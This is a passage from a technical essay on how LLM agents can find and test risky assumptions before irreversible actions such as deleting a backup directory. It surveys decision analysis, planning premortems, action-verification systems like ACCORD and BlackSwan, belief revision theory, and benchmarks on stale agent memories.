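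The two options break even at p = 0.001, so deletion is better only if the chance that this is the only copy is below 0.1%. An agent doesn't need to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, because both are far above the break-even point. But if the plausible range runs from 0.05% to 2%, it includes the break-even point, so break-even analysis doesn't help and the agent needs evidence.

If there is a 1% chance that this is the only copy, no probability of the nightly job makes deletion the better choice. Even if the agent has ruled the job out completely, deletion is worth −0.1 and quarantine is worth 4.9.

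### What a probe is worth

An agent can value a read-only probe the way it values a rollout, by how much it expects the result to improve its choice. A perfect probe would show which of the three scenarios is true. The agent would delete the directory in the 95% of cases where nobody uses it and quarantine it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. Without the probe, the best it can do is quarantine, at 4.5, so the probe is worth up to 4.75 units. (Hindsight optimization gave the same 9.25, but the agent can achieve it only with the probe.)

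Probes that each settle one question can be worth far less alone than together:

| What the agent finds out for certain | Value of the probe |
|---|---|
| Whether a nightly job needs the files | 0 |
| Whether this is the only copy | 0.95 |
| Both | 4.75 |

Checking for the job has no value on its own because the agent would choose quarantine whatever the result. Once the agent has found another copy, the same check is worth about 3.8. An agent that values its checks one at a time can therefore dismiss one it needs, just as the one-step rule for rollouts can make an agent stop simulating too early.

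Real probes also miss things. If a probe overlooks each of the two dangers with probability m and never raises a false alarm, its value is 4.75 − 13.75m, which reaches zero at m ≈ 0.35. A probe that misses more than about a third of the dangers is worth nothing here, because a clean result wouldn't justify deletion. For example, listing the programs that have files open in the directory would miss the job if the agent ran the check in the afternoon and the job ran at night. Searching the scheduler's configuration for the path would be better.

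### Methods from human planning

Planners have long looked for weak assumptions without putting numbers on them. *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), by James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, describes a method they developed for the US Army. Planners first list what a plan assumes about the future. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. For each assumption that is both, the planners choose signposts, which are events that would indicate that it is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

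The quarantine plan also has a load-bearing assumption, that anything that needs the files will run within the week. A failed job in the logs is a signpost that the directory is in use. Asking colleagues not to start new jobs that read the directory is a shaping action, and keeping the files for a second week is a hedging action.

The psychologist Gary Klein described a quicker exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2007). Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure and reads them out, and the leader uses them to strengthen the plan. People can voice doubts more easily because they have been asked to find flaws, so doing so no longer looks disloyal.

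The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied how many reasons people gave for an event, and of what kind, when they imagined it had already happened. The study couldn't establish whether those reasons were correct, though Klein cited it as showing that people who imagine this are 30% better at correctly identifying reasons. The researchers attributed the effect mainly to treating the outcome as certain, not to looking back on it. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people review a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but neither study tested whether the plans worked better afterwards.

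Robust decision making uses a computer for much of the search for assumptions that would break a plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without first deciding how likely each one is, and mark those in which it does badly. A statistical algorithm then looks for a few simple conditions that distinguish those futures. The analysts can change the plan to cope with these conditions or, as in break-even analysis, work out how likely the conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better.

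Two measures show how good such a description is. Coverage is the share of failures that meet the conditions, and density is the share of futures meeting the conditions in which the plan fails. Suppose deletion fails on 200 of 1,000 simulated servers. A scheduled job mentions the directory's path on 150 servers, and deletion fails on 120 of those. The condition "a scheduled job mentions the path" then has a coverage of 60% (120 of 200) and a density of 80% (120 of 150). It would be worth probing for, but the other 80 failures have some other cause.

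An LLM agent can do all three exercises from a prompt. It will readily give reasons why almost any plan, good or bad, could fail, so it has to find out which of those reasons are true.

### Looking for support or looking for trouble

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, first sampled 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on AppWorld to see why agents make wrong changes. In this benchmark, an agent runs errands for a simulated user across nine apps, such as email, shopping and payments. In 11 runs, the agent never looked up a fact it needed. For instance, when asked to delete a payment card everywhere, it deleted the card in one app and assumed that no other app stored one. In another 10 runs, the agent overlooked a fact that was already in its history. On ALFWorld, the household text game, 8 of 30 runs had the first problem and 20 had the second.

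The ACCORD system pauses the agent whenever it proposes an action that would change something. A second LLM agent reads the proposed action, the task and the history. It points out relevant facts from the history, runs read-only probes for missing ones, and checks whether the conditions for the action hold. If it finds a conflict, it rejects the action and sends the evidence back, and the first agent tries again. If it can't tell, its instructions are to approve the action.

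On AppWorld's harder "challenge" tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Most of that gain came from instructing the first agent to explore before acting and to read content instead of guessing it, which raised the rate to 60.4% without the second agent. On the easier tasks, the instructions raised it from 63.7% to 72.0%, and adding the second agent raised it to 78.0%.

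Reviewing actions without looking anything up made results worse. When GPT-5-mini used Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output, its success rate fell to 40.1% on the challenge tasks and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment. This fits Chen and Chen's finding that the model's predictions in self-simulation mostly repeated its existing assumptions.

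A wrong action can still pass every check that its conditions hold. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of splitting a dinner bill. An agent confirms the amount and the guest list, both of which are right, and never learns that one guest canceled by message. Their system, BlackSwan, looks for evidence against an action. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while one black swan disproves it. Before any action that changes something, the agent goes through three stages:

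1. It states what the action should accomplish. The statement covers this action only, so that unfinished parts of the task don't count against it.
2. It writes down up to five suspicions about how the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a specific part of its code. The prompt suggests five kinds: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, a hidden state of the environment, and a part of the request that the action doesn't carry out.
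3. It tests the suspicions against what it has already seen and with read-only probes. Each one ends up confirmed, dismissed or deferred. A single confirmed suspicion stops the action, and the agent writes a new one.

The agent has to decide which assumptions it doubts before it starts testing them. An agent that raises doubts and checks them in the same step tends to raise the ones it expects to settle easily. Scientists preregister their hypotheses for a similar reason.

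In one AppWorld task, a user wanted the agent to disable the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers had canceled by email. Under both systems, the agent searched for "cancel meeting" and found two emails. ACCORD's checker searched for "cancel", confirmed that the agent had dealt with both, and approved. BlackSwan's agent considered the possibility that somebody had canceled in other words, searched for phrases such as "cannot make", and found a third email, titled "Skip this time?". Similarly, an agent that searches the scheduler for the name `backup-old` and finds nothing could still miss a job that reaches the directory through a link.

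In the main comparison, all the agents used Qwen3.5-27B with its thinking mode on, so the model reasoned at length before answering. BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the 417 challenge tasks, and the unguarded agent completed 58.4%. ACCORD completed 63.5%, below the 69.8% its developers had reported. Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description because its code wasn't public, and they gave every agent one worked example in its prompt. With three examples, their version of ACCORD completed 71.9%. BlackSwan's advantage over ACCORD is therefore probably closer to 13 points than to 21, which is still large.

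They also tried other models, with one run each:

| Challenge tasks completed, % | Unguarded | ACCORD (rerun) | BlackSwan | BlackSwan's cost relative to unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 2.3× |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 5.8× |
| Qwen3.5-27B (three runs) | 58.4 | 63.5 | 84.7 | 9.4× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 8.9× |

ACCORD helped two of these four models and slightly hurt the other two. BlackSwan helped all four, though it helped GLM-5.3-Flash, the strongest, by only 6 points. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

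### What the written suspicions add

BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in many ways, so Oh and colleagues varied two features separately, with thinking mode off. The first was whether the agent considered how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. The second was whether it wrote its list down before testing or kept it implicit.

| Challenge tasks completed, % | List written before testing | List left implicit |
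|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What has to be true? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Asking an agent how its action could be wrong improved results by 5.6 points when the agent first wrote down a list of possible problems, and by 0.1 points when it didn't. Adding "consider how this might fail" to an agent's prompt will therefore probably help little unless the agent also has to write down specific doubts and settle each one.

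Even the weakest of the four versions was far ahead of the unguarded agent, which completed 48.0% of the tasks with thinking off. About 25 points of BlackSwan's 34-point gain seem to come from what all four versions share. They all check actions before running them, and they presumably share BlackSwan's other features, such as a rule that the agent must read a function's documentation before calling it and a table that matches words in the request to available functions. Checking actions at all seems to matter more than the direction of the search, though the direction matters too.

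The checks are expensive. At the same price per token, a challenge task cost about 45 cents with BlackSwan, 13 cents with ACCORD and 5 cents without a guard. Over nine times the cost is a lot to pay to check a calendar entry, but not to check a deletion that could destroy the only copy of somebody's data. An agent could reserve the full procedure for actions it can't undo.

BlackSwan also misses errors. Its most frequent failure is a required change that the agent never makes, which a check on proposed actions can't easily catch because there is no action to check. BlackSwan partly makes up for this by asking which part of the task is still undone when the agent tries to finish. It left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. But this final check raised an objection in only 20.7% of the tasks BlackSwan failed.

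A more serious gap for `backup-old` is that a deferred suspicion doesn't stop an action. If the agent suspects that no other copy exists and can't find out, BlackSwan lets the deletion go ahead. It also runs the latest draft after three rewrites, even if a confirmed suspicion about it remains unresolved. These rules keep an agent from getting stuck on a benchmark. Before a permanent deletion, not knowing whether another copy exists should be a reason to choose quarantine or ask somebody.

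*Devil's Advocate*, a method from 2024, relies even more on being able to undo actions. As Oh and colleagues describe it, the agent imagines possible failures before it acts, checks for them only afterwards, and backtracks if one has occurred. This works for mistakes the agent can undo, such as a wrong click, but the check comes too late if the agent has deleted a directory.

### A budget for probes

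An agent with a limited number of steps can't test everything. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a system called EnvProbe that decides which belief to test. It gives each belief i a priority at step t,

ρᵢ(t) = cᵢ + dᵢ(t) + sᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

where c is how important the belief is to the task, d is how directly the next action depends on it, s is how long ago the agent last checked it, and u is how unsure the agent reports being. If the highest priority passes a threshold and the budget isn't used up, the agent spends a step on looking up the true value, corrects its belief and makes a new plan.

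Each probe takes the place of an action. Suppose the agent has H steps and uses P of them for probes, the task requires K useful actions, and each action is useful with a probability of at most η. Then

P(success) ≤ min{1, η(H − P) / K}

Suppose an agent has 20 steps, needs 10 useful actions and has η = 0.6. The formula sets no limit on its chance of success if it never probes, but caps that chance at 72% if it makes eight probes. Probes are worthwhile only if they raise η by making the remaining actions better.

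Song and Cai prove that an agent can't find the errors it is confident about by testing the beliefs it is least sure of. If it is confident in four out of five of its false beliefs, this kind of testing can find at most a fifth of them. The agent is probably confident that `backup-old` is unused, but it should test that belief anyway because the deletion depends on it.

Their experiments give the scoring rule only weak support. In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it probed at regular intervals. Leaving out reported uncertainty raised this to 48.8% but cut the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%. By Song and Cai's own count, none of EnvProbe's probes in that world corrected a false belief, which they blame on a limitation of the scorer. This makes the gain over regular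 probing hard to interpret. In their spatial worlds, 34.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 38.7% when it never probed. All these results came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

### Failures that produce no error message

An agent can delete live data by mistake without getting an error from the delete command. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call such mistakes latent failures and count them in a simulated kitchen they built. Every step succeeds in their main example, in which a robot slices raw chicken, uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables, and serves the salad. The simulator tracks contamination as it spreads between objects, and checks after the last step for contaminated food and for appliances left on.

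Six LLMs each planned 100 cooking tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of error-free plans, at 17%. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans had at least one latent failure, and most of these failures were irreversible. Many other errors were less serious, such as picking up an egg while holding a bowl, and a real robot would detect them immediately.

Lu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step feedback from the simulator. With ReAct, a standard method that alternates between reasoning and acting, immediate errors fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback did not reveal the latent failures, and the extra steps the agent took to fix other errors created more chances for contamination. This is a good reason to check plans in advance, since an agent that waits for an error message will miss these mistakes.

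The researchers' own remedy is a prompt that tells the model to predict how each step will change the kitchen, check for violated conditions and hazards, and revise the step if necessary. It cut latent failures by up to 72%, with the largest reduction in Claude Opus 4.6, from 1.06 per plan to 0.30. The share of that model's plans with at least one latent failure fell less, from 29% to 20%.

Lu and colleagues separated the predictions from the hazard checks for GPT-5.4:

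| Failures per plan | Immediate | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Predicts state changes only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Checks for hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Predicting what each step would change helped with latent failures only when the model also looked for hazards. A model can correctly predict that the cutting board will be wet and the chicken sliced without considering whether the board will contaminate the next food placed on it. Likewise, a correct rollout of the deletion shows that the directory will be gone and more space will be free, but the agent still has to ask who needed the files.

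Self-Refine had made agents worse on AppWorld, but here it reduced the share of GPT-5.4's plans with a latent failure from 56% to 14%, while the new prompt reduced it to 17%. Two differences may explain Self-Refine's better result. The kitchen version came with a checklist that covered food and appliance safety. Also, general knowledge includes the danger of raw chicken, but not which emails are in a user's inbox or what runs on a particular server at night.

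### Lists of known mistakes

A checklist can also come from an agent's own history. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each practice question three times and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. An LLM compared the attempts and sorted the planning mistakes into types. After some editing by hand, three types remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too superficially. A reviewer checks each new plan against this list before the agent acts, and again whenever the agent replans.

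On the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 46.1% to 58.2%. Without the list of past mistakes, the score was 50.3%, so general criticism helped less. Without the option to replan midway, it was 51.5%. The total cost rose by 18%, far less than BlackSwan's, partly because the reviewer examines whole plans and not every action. Because the reviewer works mostly by reasoning, it can notice that a plan to delete `backup-old` lacks a check for other copies, but the agent still has to run that check.

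Some assumptions can be tested without an LLM. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that checks, before a shell command runs, that its syntax is valid, that the named program exists, and that the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones, taking about 2.5 milliseconds per command. It also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, always because it had failed to find a real option in the help text. The checks on syntax and program name alone caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

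Althoubi found a more dangerous problem in file edits. Some agents describe an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If somebody has added or removed a line above that point since the agent read the file, the edit lands in the wrong place without an error. In the tests, this corrupted 99.1% of files. An edit that quotes the text it replaces fails harmlessly if an exact match is no longer there. Deletion carries a similar risk, because a command that names only a path deletes whatever is there when it runs. The agent could instead use a script that deletes the directory only if it still matches what the agent inspected.

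Neither check tests whether the change is a good idea. The command to delete `backup-old` has valid syntax and calls an existing program with real options, and the directory may be the one the agent examined, but it could still hold the only copy of live data. Checks like these should run before those that take more work, since they settle some assumptions with very little effort.

### False alarms

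Any check strict enough to catch most bad actions will also stop some good ones. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. PreFlect's reviewer found a serious flaw in 74.4% of plans. The same agent had answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without a reviewer, so some of the flagged plans would probably have worked.

A high rejection rate is tolerable if rejection only leads the agent to write a better action, as usually seems to happen with BlackSwan. But revision can also make a plan worse. In the kitchen tests, Self-Refine raised Gemini 3 Flash's failures from 2.47 to 3.01 per plan, apparently because the model introduced new errors while fixing suspected ones.

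The share of alarms that are false depends on how common invalid commands are. In Althoubi's test, four fifths of the commands were invalid, so nearly all the alarms were correct. If only 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, the program would, at the same error rates, catch an average of 0.96 invalid commands and reject 9.9 valid ones in every 100 commands, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when a check's result is certain and showing a warning otherwise.

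In the full-disk example, false alarms do much less harm than missed dangers. If a probe catches both dangers but also flags 10% of harmless directories, about two thirds of its alarms are false. It is still worth about 4.3 units, compared with 4.75 if it raised no false alarms. Each false alarm loses 5 units, the difference between deleting and quarantining an unused directory. Each missed danger loses 95 units if a nightly job needs the files and 995 if they are the only copy. False alarms would do more harm if every alarm went to a person, who might well start approving deletions without reading the alarms.

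### Assumptions nobody lists

All these methods can test only assumptions that a person or program has listed. When Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's profile directory, it had overlooked that its shell didn't write paths in the standard Windows format. An agent that doesn't know this can hardly list the path format as an assumption. BlackSwan's broad categories may help, because "the wrong object" gives the agent a reason to check what a path points to even if it can't think of how the path could be wrong.

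Comparing independent lists of a plan's assumptions gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from all of them. Software engineers use this method, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals, to estimate how many bugs their reviewers have overlooked. If one reviewer lists eight assumptions and another lists six, with four in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they found ten, so about two are missing. The method assumes that the reviewers don't tend to miss the same things. Two LLMs probably do, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. A colleague who knows the server, or a record of past accidents there, is more likely than a second LLM to add something new.

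The agent can also allow for problems it has missed. Suppose it has confirmed that no job reads `backup-old` and that another copy exists, so deletion appears to be worth 10 and quarantine 5. Let r be the chance of an unlisted problem that would make deletion as bad as losing the only copy. Deletion is then worth 10 − 1,010r and quarantine 5 − 10r, so deletion is better only if r is below 1 in 200. The agent can't calculate r from its list, but it can compare 1 in 200 with how often deletions that looked safe have gone wrong before. If it has no such record, quarantine has the advantage of protecting against unlisted problems that show up within the week.

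## Discarding beliefs that are out of date

An assumption can pass every check and still be false by the time the agent relies on it. Suppose the agent examined `backup-old` 30 days ago, found that nothing used it and wrote "unused" in its notes. Today the disk is full, so the agent reads the note and simulates deleting the directory. If a job has started reading the directory since the check, even a perfect world model will predict the wrong outcome, because every rollout starts from the outdated note.

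If a fact like this one has a 1% chance of changing each day, the chance that it hasn't changed after 30 days is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. This example assumes that any change means a nightly job now needs the files. Under the payoffs from the table of scenarios, deletion was worth 10 and quarantine 5 on the day of the check. After 30 days, deletion is worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 100 = −18.6 and quarantine is worth 2.4, even though the agent's notes are the same.

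### Predicting, then reweighting

Bayesian filtering is the standard way to keep a belief state current. The agent repeats two steps. It predicts how the world may have changed since the last observation, and then it adjusts for what it observes now:

b̄ₜ(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ ∣ s, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s)

bₜ(s′) ∝ P(oₜ ∣ s′) b̄ₜ(s′)

The first step lowers the probability of "unused" from 100% to 74% over the 30 days, even if the agent observes nothing. A file of notes has no such step. The second step multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

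A particle filter does the same with a finite collection of possible worlds, called particles. POMCP also represents its beliefs this way. Suppose the agent has 1,000 particles, and the directory is unused in all of them on the day of the check. Each day, every "unused" particle has a 1% chance of switching to "in use", so after 30 days about 260 have switched. The agent then searches the scheduler's configuration and finds no job. If such a search overlooks 5% of jobs, each "in use" particle gets a weight of 0.05 and each "unused" particle a weight of 1. The agent draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights, and about 17 of them are "in use". If the search overlooked 90% of jobs, about 240 would be "in use".

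Redrawing the particles concentrates them on likely states, but it can also delete the true state. Suppose `backup-old` is the only copy of live data in 10 of the 1,000 particles. The agent reads an old wiki page saying that everything on the server has a second copy, and such a page is ten times less likely to exist if the directory is the only copy. The scenario's probability falls to about 0.1%, or one particle on average, and the agent has a 36% chance of drawing no particles for it. If that happens and the page is wrong, the agent can't use later evidence to correct the mistake, because reweighting multiplies the scenario's weight, which is now zero.

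Chance alone can have the same effect. If the agent redraws its particles every day and learns nothing about copies, the number of "only copy" particles still drifts at random. After 30 days, there is a slightly better than even chance that all 10 have disappeared, in which case the agent has ruled out a danger without any evidence against it.

This problem, called particle depletion, has several partial remedies. The agent can redraw only when a few particles hold most of the weight. It can also reserve some particles, with small weights, for rare but serious scenarios. The prediction step can restore a lost state if the model includes a way to reach it, such as somebody deleting the other copy.

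### Recording what each belief rests on

Most LLM agents store sentences, not probabilities, so an older method suits them better. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 records the reasons for each belief so that a program can withdraw the belief when its reasons fail. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) explains that the system labels each belief "in" or "out" and stores one or more justifications for it, which are the beliefs the program derived it from. For example, an agent might derive "safe to delete" from "no job reads it" and "another copy exists". It might base the first on a search of the scheduler and the second on two separate sources, a backup log and a storage server listing.

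If the agent learns that its search of the scheduler was faulty, the system follows the links forward and labels "no job reads it" as out, then "safe to delete" as out too. If the backup log turns out to be wrong, "another copy exists" stays in because the storage listing still supports it.

The links also speed up the search for the cause of a contradiction. In Shapiro's example, a contradiction appears when a program adds its 101st statement. A program that works backward in time removes the 100th statement, then the 99th, and so on until the contradiction disappears. A program that has recorded justifications can go directly to the statements that produced the contradiction.

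A justification can also depend on the absence of another belief. For example, the agent could assume "no job reads it" by default as long as it does not believe "a job reads it". Once the agent adds such a job, the system withdraws the default and every belief that depends on it.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, from 1986, labels each belief with the sets of basic assumptions that would support it. The system treats a belief as current if the agent now accepts every assumption in at least one of its sets. To see what would follow if there were no other copy, the agent removes the assumption that one exists and reads off which beliefs remain, without deriving them again. This is convenient for comparing scenarios, but 20 assumptions allow more than a million combinations.

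Both versions can list the assumptions behind a contradiction, but they need another rule to choose which one to give up. One system that Shapiro helped build asks the user to choose. Both versions also react only to what the agent learns. If a colleague adds a job and the agent never looks at the scheduler again, neither version will withdraw the outdated belief.

### Giving up as little as possible

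The best-known rules for choosing what to give up come from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. Their theory, known as AGM, treats an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from them. To accept a new fact α, the agent first removes whatever implies that α is false and then adds α:

K ∗ α = (K − ¬α) + α

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains two AGM conditions that express minimal change. After the revision, the agent believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new belief and what follows from them together. If the new belief doesn't contradict the old ones, the agent keeps all its old beliefs.

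Suppose the agent believes that the scheduler lists every job on the server and that no listed job reads the `backup-old` directory, so it concludes that no job reads the directory. An access log then shows that a job read it last night. The agent has to give up one of its two premises, but not both, and it has no reason to change its belief about the directory's size. In AGM, the choice depends on how firmly the agent holds each belief, a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. The agent read the list itself but only assumed that it was complete, so it should give up the assumption. It then also has a reason to check other directories it has called unused.

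*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys the theory and the objections to it. Some objections are practical, since a set that contains every consequence of its members is infinite, and exact revision is too slow for large collections of beliefs even when a program stores only the basic ones. AGM also doesn't record where a belief came from or specify how to obtain the entrenchment ranking, and it places few constraints on how one revision should affect the next.

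Other objections concern the rules themselves. Under AGM, the agent always accepts new information, so one faulty log entry would override a well-tested belief. Later theories let the agent reject such input. The recovery condition is also controversial, because it requires that an agent that removes a belief and later adds it back regain all its old beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that the nightly report reads `backup-old`, and therefore that some program does. It then loses trust in its source and gives up both beliefs. A week later, it learns that a virus scanner reads the directory. This means that some program reads the directory, so under the recovery condition the agent must again believe that the nightly report reads it.

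The main problem with using AGM revision on outdated beliefs is that it corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished this from updating beliefs when the world changes. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two directories, `backup-old` and `backup-new`, is in use, but not which. A colleague then starts a job that reads `backup-old`. This contradicts nothing the agent believes, so under AGM revision it keeps every earlier belief and concludes that `backup-new` is unused. But `backup-new` may have been the one in use all along, and the colleague's job would not have changed that, so the agent could delete live data.

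### How long a belief should last

Since nobody may tell the agent about a change, it can give each belief a lifetime. Let G be what the agent gains over the cautious option by acting on the belief if it is true, and L what it loses if the belief is false. Acting is the better choice while the chance of error is below q\* = G / (G + L). If the fact changes with probability λ a day, the chance of error reaches q\* after

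T = ln(1 − q\*) / ln(1 − λ) ≈ q\*/λ days

For `backup-old`, G is 5 units. L is 95 if a nightly job needs the files and 995 if they are the only copy.

| | Fact changes 1% a day | Fact changes 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| If wrong, a nightly job fails | 5 days | 51 days |
| If wrong, the only copy is lost | 12 hours | 5 days |

Whether a note is too old therefore depends on what the agent will use it for. An agent that only reports which directories look unused could rely on a much older check.

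Rechecking often makes sense well before a belief expires. If a reliable check lowers the payoff by 1 unit, it is worth running once the chance of error exceeds 1 in 95, which happens after about a day in the top left case. A search of the scheduler takes seconds, so the agent should repeat it right before the deletion.

The formula needs a rate of change, which the agent has to estimate from logs. Real changes also come in bursts, such as when a team moves its jobs to a new server. After an event like that, the agent should recheck every belief about the jobs, however recent.

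The date on a note should be the date of the last check, not the date when the agent last wrote the note down. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a prompt that contained the current value from an authoritative tool and a note with an outdated value. The largest model always ignored a plain note but always followed one that looked newer and more credible than the tool's value. A later date had a larger effect on the two bigger models than on the two smaller ones, and one day's difference was enough. An agent that copies "unused" into a fresh summary creates the same problem for itself by giving an old fact a new date.

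### Memories that agents fail to retire

Many changes reach an agent only indirectly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether LLMs notice them. Their benchmark contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark by a user makes an earlier one false without saying so. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has to carry over to a different fact, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed both remarks in long conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

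- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds.
- A request with a false premise takes the old belief for granted, such as asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request, such as asking for a commuting plan, mentions neither remark but depends on the new situation.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of scenario.

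| | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| LightMem (memory system, GPT-4o mini) | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem (prototype, GPT-4o mini) | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models without a memory system. All these models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The low scores on false premises are the most worrying for an agent that deletes files. A user who writes "delete the old unused backup" also assumes that the backup is unused, and the agent has to notice when that is no longer true.

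LightMem retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the false-premise requests but still answered 99% of those cases wrongly, so finding the new information was not the main problem. When it stored a new remark, it often found the related old one but marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating, so both usually stayed in its memory.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outdated entry reduces accuracy. The researchers gave two models four numbered facts and told them that later facts replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the current fact came with three unrelated ones. When the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated facts, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every new error repeated the outdated value. The models may have made these errors partly because the outdated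 values often matched common knowledge, while the "current" ones were invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*.

Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to settle such conflicts when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. An LLM decides whether each related memory should stay active, become stale, give way to a new value or count as unknown. The system also reviews memories that the change could affect indirectly, such as those about a user's commute after the user breaks a leg. When it answers a question, it treats only active memories as current.

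CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMem relies on a fixed list of topics about a user's life, so it would need a different list for a file server.

STALE also doesn't measure how often a system discards memories that are still true, since every question concerns a belief that has become false. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the answer marked correct is that the user has moved away. The user could be on vacation, so a Bayesian filter would lower the probability that the user still lives in Portland without ruling it out.

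### Passing doubt along the links

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the memories of LLM agents. Their system stores memories in a graph whose links show which memory supports another and which decisions used it. When new evidence arrives, an LLM identifies the memories that it directly replaces. A fixed procedure then follows the links and gives each memory one of four grades. If the agent learns of a new job that reads `backup-old`, the grades might be:

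| Memory | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The directory is 40 GB" | Active | Doesn't depend on the changed fact |
| "Deletion is safe" | Needs verification | The replaced memory supported it |
| "Delete it on Friday" | Historical only | A decision that used a memory now in doubt |
| "No job reads the directory" | Superseded | New evidence replaces it |

PACMI keeps every memory and adjusts its relevance score to suit the question. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one. The adjustments for the other two grades fall between these values. For a question about the past, it favors historical and superseded memories. This lets the agent explain after an accident why it believed last month that the directory was unused. A separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the question and gives the model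 the correct fact.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, and the best competing system made 29. The difference came entirely from questions with a false premise, of which PACMI answered 97% correctly and its competitor 71%. A system that simply rewrote old memories correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past. In one case, it replaced "accountant" with "data scientist" and could no longer name the user's earlier profession.

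In all three of its errors, PACMI detected the false premise, but the model then wrote a poor answer. One answer correctly said that the user no longer lived in London but omitted the user's current home, San Francisco. Another gave generic investment advice when it should have said that the memory contained no specific recommendation.

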